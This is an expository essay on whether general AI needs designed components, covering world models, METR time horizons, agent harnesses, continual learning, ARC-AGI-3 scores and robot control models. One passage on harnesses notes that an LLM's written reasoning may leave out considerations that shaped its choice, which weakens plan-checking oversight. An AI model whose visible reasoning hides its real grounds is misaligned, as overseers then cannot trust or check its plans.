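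Reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen habits of thought that a model has already learned from human writing. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small language models, Qwen and Llama, on a number puzzle. Qwen improved much more than Llama. Even before this training, Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned bad approaches and set subgoals. When the researchers first gave Llama examples of such behaviour, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples led to wrong answers. Planning in language models therefore seems to need suitable examples from pretraining and a training signal that rewards success, but not a planner written by engineers.

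### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent without a designed world model may still have learned one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that, under certain conditions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have done so. Writers use the term for various things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues mean something precise, a set of estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action. They make the following assumptions:

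- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of what happens after each action never change.
- The agent doesn't choose at random, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

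A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that someone can recover by observing how the agent chooses. The theorem limits the error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, so the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one would. For goals with only two subgoals, the limit on the error is 0.60, which is too loose to be much use. With 50 subgoals it falls to 0.085, and with 500 to 0.027. The limit is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001 and there are 50 subgoals, the error could be almost seven times as large as P. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard without having learned about an accident that happens once in a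 thousand attempts.

One can recover the estimates by offering the agent a series of choices that work like bets. For example, a lever might sometimes open a door. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most six times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than six times. The agent cannot change how often the lever works, so its best choice depends only on that probability. If the true probability is 70%, a capable agent presses blue, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. If the limit rises to seven, the agent presses red, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The switch at seven out of ten shows that the probability is about 70%. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete model without looking inside the agent.

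The result does not apply to agents that pursue only goals they can reach in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly even if its choices contain no useful information about these probabilities. They tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The model also improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

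*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. For partly random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. This makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, though it still assumes a fixed list of states and unchanging probabilities, which an office does not have.

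The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent has a separate part that holds it. Someone who watched which trains an experienced commuter takes to many destinations could reconstruct much of the timetable, but this would not prove that the commuter owns a timetable or consults one before every journey. In a neural network, too, the information may be spread across millions of weights that also do other things. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

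They nevertheless see their result as a reason to design explicit world models. Since a general agent must learn a model anyway, engineers might as well build one directly, making it easier to inspect and reducing the experience needed to train it. But someone who favours a single general learner could draw the opposite conclusion from the same theorem, because a sufficiently capable system will acquire a world model even if nobody builds one. The proof does not address the practical question of which method would produce a general agent sooner.

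### How long agents stay on course

LeCun has argued that language models are bad at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each step has an independent probability e of a fatal error, the chance of completing n steps is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time if every error were fatal. If it notices and corrects nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to 90%. How long an agent can keep working towards a goal therefore depends heavily on how well it checks and revises its work.

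METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends working. METR estimates the horizon by giving agents more than a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve to their success rates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

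David Rein of METR described the latest of these measurements, for Opus 4.6, as "extremely noisy". Its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few that it reliably failed. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR gave a similar caution about the next record, roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

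METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Even if that estimate has a wide margin of error, it counts against the argument that errors must accumulate.

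But METR's original tasks demand less control than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR itself has listed. A computer scores every task, so the tasks call for fewer value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom does much harm. A programming agent can usually run the tests again, whereas an employee who sends the wrong contract to a client may not get a second chance. The 50% reliability standard is also low for most work, and horizons at 80% are much shorter.

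The newer tasks suggest where agents still have trouble. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants spent about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% improvement. Six AI models each started from an already highly optimised version and had up to $10,000 to spend. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR found that agents were often cheaper than people for small improvements but fell behind as budgets grew. For people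 on the project, most of their time had gone to ideas that failed, so a large part of the job was deciding what to try next.

Data from real work suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention does not always mean that the agent had gone wrong, since the researcher might have changed their mind. But the figure covers only tasks that succeeded, and it leaves out those where OpenAI's automatic classifier could not determine the outcome. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence that they cannot plan at that level, because a decision takes few words and researchers may prefer to make it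 themselves.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. One would expect this gap, because real tasks come with unclear instructions and depend on other people's work. The gap does not show which part of the agent is failing.

METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, where people were still in charge. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI had sped up progress mostly by assisting human researchers, but also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

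### What the harness contributes

All these agents run in a harness, so part of their control comes from ordinary software. The simplest harness sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, runs the command that the model writes, adds the result to the record and repeats. The functions of goal-directed control are then divided quite differently from those in the designed planners:

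| Function | LeCun's design | MuZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the goal | Configurator and cost module | Reward built into the game | Prompt, which the harness supplies at each step |
| Predicting results | World model | Learned functions g and f | The language model, internally or in writing |
| Choosing | Actor | Tree search | The language model |
| Checking | Perception and cost module | Rewards from the game | Tests and other tools, which the harness runs and the model interprets |
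| Revising | New search after each action | New search after each move | The language model, often with human help |

The harness is a designed part, and the agent could not do a long task without one. But unlike MuZero's tree search, a simple loop does not predict outcomes or compare plans. It only relays messages and regularly gives the model the same instructions. If this is enough for a week-long programming task, most of the planning takes place in the language model.

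Some more elaborate harnesses use one copy of the model to write a plan, others to carry out the steps and another to look for mistakes, and may store notes outside the model. This divides the work much as LeCun's modules would. But developers can use the same trained network for every role and change only the prompt, so they are organising a general learner rather than adding a specialised one. To find out how much these arrangements help, researchers would have to run one model in several harnesses, from a bare loop to many copies with separate roles, and compare the results on the same long tasks.

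A missing training signal explains the agents' failures better than a missing planner does. On long tasks, agents do best when there are clear tests and worst when somebody has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Without a working planner, they should fail at most long tasks, including those that a computer can score. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. A learner that rarely gets feedback on such choices is unlikely to become good at them.

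LeCun could reply that the missing part is a critic, a component that estimates early whether a line of research will succeed. This is plausible, and a separate critic might learn such judgements from fewer examples. But it would still need examples of good and bad research directions, and it often takes years to find out which are which.

A better argument for a separate planner is that it makes oversight easier. If an agent has an explicit world model and lists its intended actions, another program can check the plan against a safety rule before the agent acts. A language model's written reasoning can be checked in a similar way, but it may omit considerations that affected the model's choice. An employer might therefore want a designed planner, or at least a designed check on the plan, even if the agent could do the job without a designed planner.

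## Memory and learning after training

A plan that takes months also depends on memory. A conference organiser might discover in the second week that one speaker never answers email, and by the tenth week phone her out of habit. New accountants, nurses and plumbers pick up facts and habits like this. Most of these are not in any manual, and some will be out of date within a year.

Using an LLM does not change its weights, so it starts each job with the weights it had when training ended. It can respond to later events only if they are described in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Software can store notes elsewhere, but a note affects the model only after the software copies it into the window.

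Developers could instead train the model a little on each new experience. This tends to damage what a neural network has already learned. The way the brain seems to avoid that damage is one of the better arguments for a separate memory module.

### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose a tiny network predicts whether a bird can fly by adding up one weight for each of the bird's features. A total of 9 means that it can fly, and 0 means that it can't. All the weights start at 0. A robin's features are "feathers", "beak" and "robin", so training on robins raises these three weights to 3 each. A penguin's features are "feathers", "beak" and "penguin", so its total is 6. Training on penguins alone then lowers each of the penguin's three weights by 2, which corrects its total to 0 but reduces the robin's to 5.

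| | After training on robins | After training on penguins alone | After alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for feathers | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Weight for beak | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Weight for robin | 3 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Weight for penguin | 0 | −2 | −3.6 |
| Robin's score (should be 9) | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Penguin's score (should be 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Alternating between the birds takes longer, but the network gets both right because it comes to rely less on feathers and beaks and more on the species.

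In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly found the same effect in a larger network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals. When they taught it only about penguins, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

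Learning something new can make a neural network forget almost everything it learned before. In a classic memory experiment, people learn pairs of words such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". Afterwards they can still recall more than half of the first list. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a neural network a similar task in 1989, it lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second right. They called this catastrophic interference.

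Making the network use different units for different things could reduce the interference, but sharing units also lets a network generalise. After McClelland and colleagues taught their network only one fact about sparrows, that they are birds, it correctly inferred others because it represented sparrows much like robins and canaries. A network that shared no units between things would have had to learn each of those facts separately.

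### Two learning systems in the brain

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems, in what is known as complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus learns fast, storing a compressed record of each event in a small proportion of its neurons, so that the records of even similar events overlap little. The cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which allow it to find what many experiences have in common. During rest, sleep and reminiscence, the hippocampus reactivates its records in the cortex, a process called replay. Each replay changes the cortex slightly. Replays of new events are mixed with other experience, so the cortex can absorb the new events without losing older knowledge.

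The theory explains a strange pattern in amnesia. In the 1950s a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., who could then no longer form lasting memories of events. H.M. also lost his memories of events from the weeks and months before the operation, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. Patients like him can still gradually learn some skills, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

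Experiments on rats rule out the simplest alternative, that old memories are just the strong ones that haven't faded yet. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience behaved as if it had never happened. Rats with later damage remembered it much better, so something about the memory must have changed in the meantime. In people this change may take 15 years or more. McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers dispute that later damage spares more of the memory, and their simulations are abstract and don't model real neurons.

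This argument applies to AI more directly than most arguments from the brain, because it does not depend on the accidents of evolution. Any system that keeps related knowledge in shared weights will have trouble learning one new thing quickly. DeepMind took up the idea early. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) published an update of the theory, and Kumaran, who worked at DeepMind, told R&D World that the theory had inspired part of the company's Atari-playing networks. Those networks included a simple designed module, a buffer that stored recent episodes of play and replayed them in mixed order, which kept one run of similar experiences from dominating the learning.

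An LLM already has rough equivalents of both systems. Its weights learn slowly from a large and varied body of text, and its context window can take in a new fact immediately without changing the weights. It has no replay from the context window to the weights. Developers mix new material with old when they train the next version, but this may happen months later, and the new material need not include anything from a particular office.

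### Weights, notes and context

The most direct remedy is to keep changing the weights while limiting how much the model forgets. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested a language model that contains a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on other factual questions fell by 11%. For the same amount of new learning, the score fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

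These slots work somewhat like the hippocampus in the theory, since different facts share few of them. The tests covered facts, which need little generalisation, so they do not show whether the method could also teach a skill. The researchers also chose what the model learned. An assistant that learned from its daily work would need some way to decide what was worth learning, and its developers would have to keep checking that it was still safe. *A Definition of AGI* suggests that a memory module could be, for example, a LoRA adapter that continually adjusts the model. Lin's result suggests that such an adapter could make the model forget what it already knew, though mixing older examples into the training might reduce the forgetting.

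A second remedy leaves the weights fixed and stores notes outside the model. In September 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool that lets Claude create, read and edit files that remain available in later sessions. It also released a feature that clears old search results and other tool output from the context window as it fills up. In Anthropic's own test on complicated searches, clearing old output improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory files raised the improvement to 39%. Performance was thus about 8% higher with the files than with clearing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). But a search task is a poor test of notes, because their main advantage should appear over weeks.

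A third approach is to keep more of the past in the context window. This requires no decision about what to write down, but it takes much more computation. A standard transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Windows also fill up. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which an employee who reads, hears and writes 25,000 words a day would reach in six working weeks. Developers therefore use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when it becomes too long.

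OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measured how much such choices matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record exceeded 175,000 characters it deleted the oldest messages too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model no longer had to interpret the game afresh at every turn. It scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much.

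OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in making its models and settings look good, but the mechanism is easy to understand. The window was about the same size in both conditions, so its contents caused the improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

In September 2026 the organisation that runs the benchmark made a similar comparison with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks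 before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also reduced the cost at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

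In the Standard column, low effort oddly did worse than none. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off has to put its thoughts into visible text, which the harness can keep, while ideas from a little hidden reasoning are soon lost.

The harness explains only part of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW points out that those results came from different harnesses. Astra was evidently good at writing notes for itself. It invented a compact shorthand that recorded, for example, which mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten, and in what order.

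Astra's memory did not have to last long in these games. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary, says that Astra's learning "dies with the run". ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended, with fixed mechanics, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. A high score therefore shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar task quickly if it remembers what it has done, but it is little evidence of whether the model could remember a client's preferences months later.

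One half of OpenAI's context management, compaction, fits the definition of a designed module fairly well, because engineers decided that there should be a summary, when to make it and what it replaces. The other half, keeping the model's reasoning, fits less well because it adds no component and only stops the software from deleting text the model has written. ARC Prize tested the two together, so nobody can tell from its figures how much each contributed.

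OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the Standard harness deletes reasoning that the model was trained to use. A model trained with the deletions might write fuller notes and do better. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games on the Standard harness, where the model has to keep its own notes. On that view, the learning core should learn to manage memory. But even the Standard harness has to store the notes, and neither harness changes the model's weights, so both lack a counterpart to the part of the brain's memory system that turns recent events into lasting knowledge.

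### A score of zero for storage

The best-known evidence that memory is the weak point of LLMs comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, worth 10% each, and tests them with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which was GPT-5's only zero. The memory storage tasks include giving the name of somebody met yesterday, summarising a film from last weekend and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

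The total hides how serious a zero can be. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* similarly concedes that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that weak abilities count for more. For example, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is only 1.9, even with a tiny number in place of the zero.

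These scores are for models that are now old, and in August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A new score for storage would depend heavily on whether the testers allowed a harness that saves notes. The paper calls long context windows and search tools "capability contortions" because they use one strength to cover for a different weakness, and it argues that long contexts will not scale to tasks that require weeks of experience.

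The ten abilities come from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Such correlations show which abilities are worth measuring separately, but not what produces them, so the ten abilities should not be read as a list of parts. One part can produce several abilities, as when a single network learns to read, write and do algebra. Some abilities also draw on several parts. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory, and the paper stresses that its ten abilities depend on each other. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten without needing a new module for each. The zero for storage shows that a function was missing because the weights were frozen, and any of the three remedies might supply it.

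### Whether large models can do without continual learning

Byrnes expects human-level AI to update its world model continually, as the brain does. In an online discussion, a reader objected that it makes little difference whether an AI learns a skill itself or other AIs do the research needed to train it, since either way an AI ends up able to do the task. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. He thinks supporters of LLMs would propose gathering emails and files from many successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant to train in. Human owners do neither of these things. They open a restaurant and figure it out. Byrnes argued that the data for such projects are often slow or expensive to collect, and sometimes do not exist. The reader's objection is fair for restaurants in general but weaker for a particular restaurant, because its suppliers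 and regular customers aren't in anyone's training data.

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning a major bottleneck. He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher sends the student away and improves the written instructions for the next one, but no student will play well just from reading them. He therefore doubted that written summaries could capture the unspoken knowledge that makes an experienced employee valuable.

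Asterisk reports that other researchers, who trust a large model's stored knowledge, think it may not need to keep learning at all. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "models learn within the context" and that developers could train them specifically to do this better. He added that a model might even update its weights during a conversation, and said such ideas were very close to existing ones. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, and Hiscott are a little less confident. They think ordinary engineering can probably fix every other weakness on the list, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps comparable to the first reasoning models.

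Later results have strengthened the second group's case. Agents with fixed weights now finish some software tasks that take people days. Notes can also be programs. In another ARC-AGI-3 harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. While playing a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The model can reuse a skill stored as a program without relearning it. This only partly answers Patel's objection, because nobody can write such a program for playing the saxophone with feeling or sensing when a client is about to leave.

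Software is also an unusually favourable case, because most of what a programmer needs to know is already in the files. In many other jobs, somebody would first have to write down for the AI what a new colleague would notice. If employers have to do this, they are rearranging the work around the AI, and the AI is not yet human-substitutable. An agent that noticed these things itself and kept good notes would avoid the problem, even if its weights never changed.

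## Robots and control of a body

An AI with good notes might run an office, but a human-substitutable AI would also have to do physical jobs, such as plumbing, in buildings it had never seen. It would have to crawl under a sink, feel whether a joint is tight and turn a wrench without cracking the pipe. Controlling a robot is therefore a demanding test of whether one general learning system is enough, especially as several structures outside the cortex help to control movement in humans.

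### Movement in brains and machines

The spinal cord can pull a hand off a hot stove before the person feels any pain. It also contains circuits that produce the rhythm of walking. After surgeons cut through a cat's spinal cord, the cat can learn to step with its hind legs on a moving treadmill, although its brain no longer controls those legs. The brainstem helps with balance and posture.

The cerebellum, which has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, corrects movements by learning from mistakes. People who throw balls while wearing prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, miss at first but soon learn to compensate. In a 1996 experiment by Martin, Thach and colleagues, many patients with damage to the cerebellum kept missing. Unlike the spinal circuits, which provide innate control, the cerebellum is a second learning system with its own error signals. An AI might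 need something like the cerebellum even if it needed no built-in reflexes.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is much more recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. A second explanation today is that the internet contains a vast amount of text but hardly any records of what muscles or motors were doing.

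### From camera image to motor command

For decades, engineers divided a robot's software into perception, planning and control. To pick up a cup, one program found the cup in the camera image and estimated its position, another calculated a path for the arm that avoided obstacles, and a third moved the motors along that path. This arrangement makes faults easy to trace and works well in factories, where objects arrive in known positions. But an error in the first program carries over to the other two, and a crumpled shirt is hard to describe by its position and shape.

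A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces most of this with a neural network. Developers usually start from a network that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings of people controlling robots. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, which controls a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. It works like this:

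1. Four cameras photograph the room. The software turns each image into lists of numbers, and adds the user's instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. The network writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller set of weights, called the action expert, uses the images, joint positions and subtask to produce a short sequence of movements. Each movement is a list of 18 or 19 numbers, which are target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the base.
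4. The robot gets 50 of these lists per second, and simple controllers drive the motors towards the targets.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the network continues from there. It chooses subtasks less often than movements.

The controllers in step 4 are the only part of the old software that remains. For a joint, they follow a rule of this kind:

motor force = k₁ × (target − position) − k₂ × speed

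The first term pushes the joint harder the further it is from its target, and the second slows it so it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose k₁ and k₂. The robot has no program for planning a path or detecting collisions, so the network has to learn to avoid the furniture.

The action expert produces its numbers in an unusual way because people do the same task differently. Suppose a vase stands between the robot and a plate. Half the recorded operators went round it on the left, which we can call −1, and half on the right, +1. A network that learned to give the average answer would output 0 and hit the vase. Black and colleagues therefore use a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes each recorded movement with random noise:

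mixture = τ × recorded movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here, τ is a number between 0 and 1. If the recorded movement is 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and τ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.3. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the total change from the noise to the movement, in this case an increase of 1.0. In use, the action expert starts with pure noise and turns it into a movement in ten small steps. The starting noise determines whether the arm goes left or right, and both routes avoid the vase.

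### One network or two speeds

In π0.5, one model chooses both the subtasks and the movements. Other companies use two networks that run at different speeds. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, announced Helix in February 2025. A large network interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a network about a hundredth its size updates the movements of the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1, released a month later, has a similar design. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, a reasoning model plans the task, looks things up on the web if necessary and gives instructions in ordinary language to a separate vision-language-action (VLA) model.

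These designs split control between a large model and a smaller network mainly for speed. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in the half-second that a large model might need to respond. The smaller network can react sooner, while the large one interprets the user's request. Faster chips would make the split less necessary, so these designs are weak evidence that a general learner cannot learn movement.

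The companies also disagree about how separate the parts should be. Figure trains both of its networks together, so errors in movement also change the large network's weights. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's newer model, in which the action expert can read everything in the large network, but the action expert's errors do not change that network's weights. The large network learns from its own error measure, which is more stable. The engineers gave it this separate training signal because it made training work better.

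π0.7 has more designed parts than its predecessor. The main network has 4 billion parameters, or weights, and the action expert has 860 million. An encoder compresses recent video so that the robot can take account of what happened a moment ago. A second copy of the architecture chooses the subtasks. A separate world model, based on an image generator with 14 billion parameters, draws what the cameras should see once the current subtask is complete. An instruction to open the fridge does not specify how to grip the handle, but a picture of the gripper on the handle does.

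Nearly all the contents of these parts come from training, and several of the parts started as general models of images and text. This design is close to the view that a learning core needs several designed parts, though engineers chose the parts to make a robot work rather than copying them from the brain. But Ai and colleagues credit the model's new abilities mainly to more varied data and more detailed prompts.

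### Unfamiliar homes and bodies

A robot that works only in the laboratory where it trained is of little use to an employer, so Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took about two to five minutes, and it succeeded consistently over ten trials per task. In demonstrations, it cleaned whole kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes.

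Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and the scores measure the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50% without finishing the task. Robots with more built-in structure had already worked in unfamiliar homes. Black and colleagues acknowledge this but say those robots were limited to basic actions such as picking things up.

In a more informative experiment, researchers varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more places. The version trained on data from 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test homes, which suggests that training on a variety of places can largely replace experience of a particular home.

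General experience also mattered. The team had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other robots, the web and descriptions of subtasks. Performance fell significantly when the researchers removed the recordings from other kinds of robot. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot much worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of object by name. These results favour a general learner, because knowledge from one body and one kind of data helped with another.

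π0.7 extends this to new tasks. According to Ai and colleagues, it folded a T-shirt on a robot for which they had no laundry data at all, and did as well as expert human operators who were controlling that robot for the task for the first time. It also operated an espresso machine as well as earlier models that had practised specific tasks by reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes this as showing the first signs of "compositional generalization", which means combining familiar skills to do something new. Google DeepMind made a similar claim for Gemini Robotics 1.5, saying that skills learned on a two-armed robot also worked on a humanoid without extra training. In both cases, the developer was testing its own product.

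Part of π0.7's success comes from learning from bad examples. Earlier models trained mostly on good demonstrations, because a network that imitates everything also imitates mistakes. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The network learned what clumsy and skilful attempts look like, and when the robot is used, the software prompts it for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. The Decision Transformer used target rewards in much the same way. People still had to supply the quality scores, so this method still needs someone to decide what counts as doing a job well.

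A person can also talk the robot step by step through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers can then train the part that chooses subtasks on these instructions, so that the robot does the whole task alone. This is closer to how a new employee learns than collecting hundreds of demonstrations is, except that the robot needs an engineer to run the training afterwards.

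### Planning with a world model

The VLAs above mostly imitate recorded movements. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which uses LeCun's method for building world models, instead predicts what different movements would lead to and chooses between them. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which contain no information about motor commands, so the researchers froze the video network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The second network learned to predict how moving the gripper would change the scene. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the robot had succeeded.

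To give the robot a goal, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The system then looks for an action, a, with the lowest score:

score(a) = |predicted scene after a − goal scene|

The video network turns each scene into a list of numbers, and the bars mean the total difference between the two lists. In one comparison, the software tried 800 random movements, kept the best ones, tried 800 more that resembled them, and so on for ten rounds. The robot made the resulting movement, took a new picture and planned again. Each step took 16 seconds to calculate, and a pick-and-place task had up to 18 steps, so the calculations for one task could take almost five minutes.

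The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, an earlier VLA that had learned from over a million robot recordings and that they trained further on the same collection of arm recordings. The combined results were:

| Task | Successes of V-JEPA 2 in 20 trials | Successes of Octo in 20 trials |
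|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 20 | 20 |
| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 3 |
| Move while holding a box | 15 | 14 |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 16 | 3 |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 13 | 2 |

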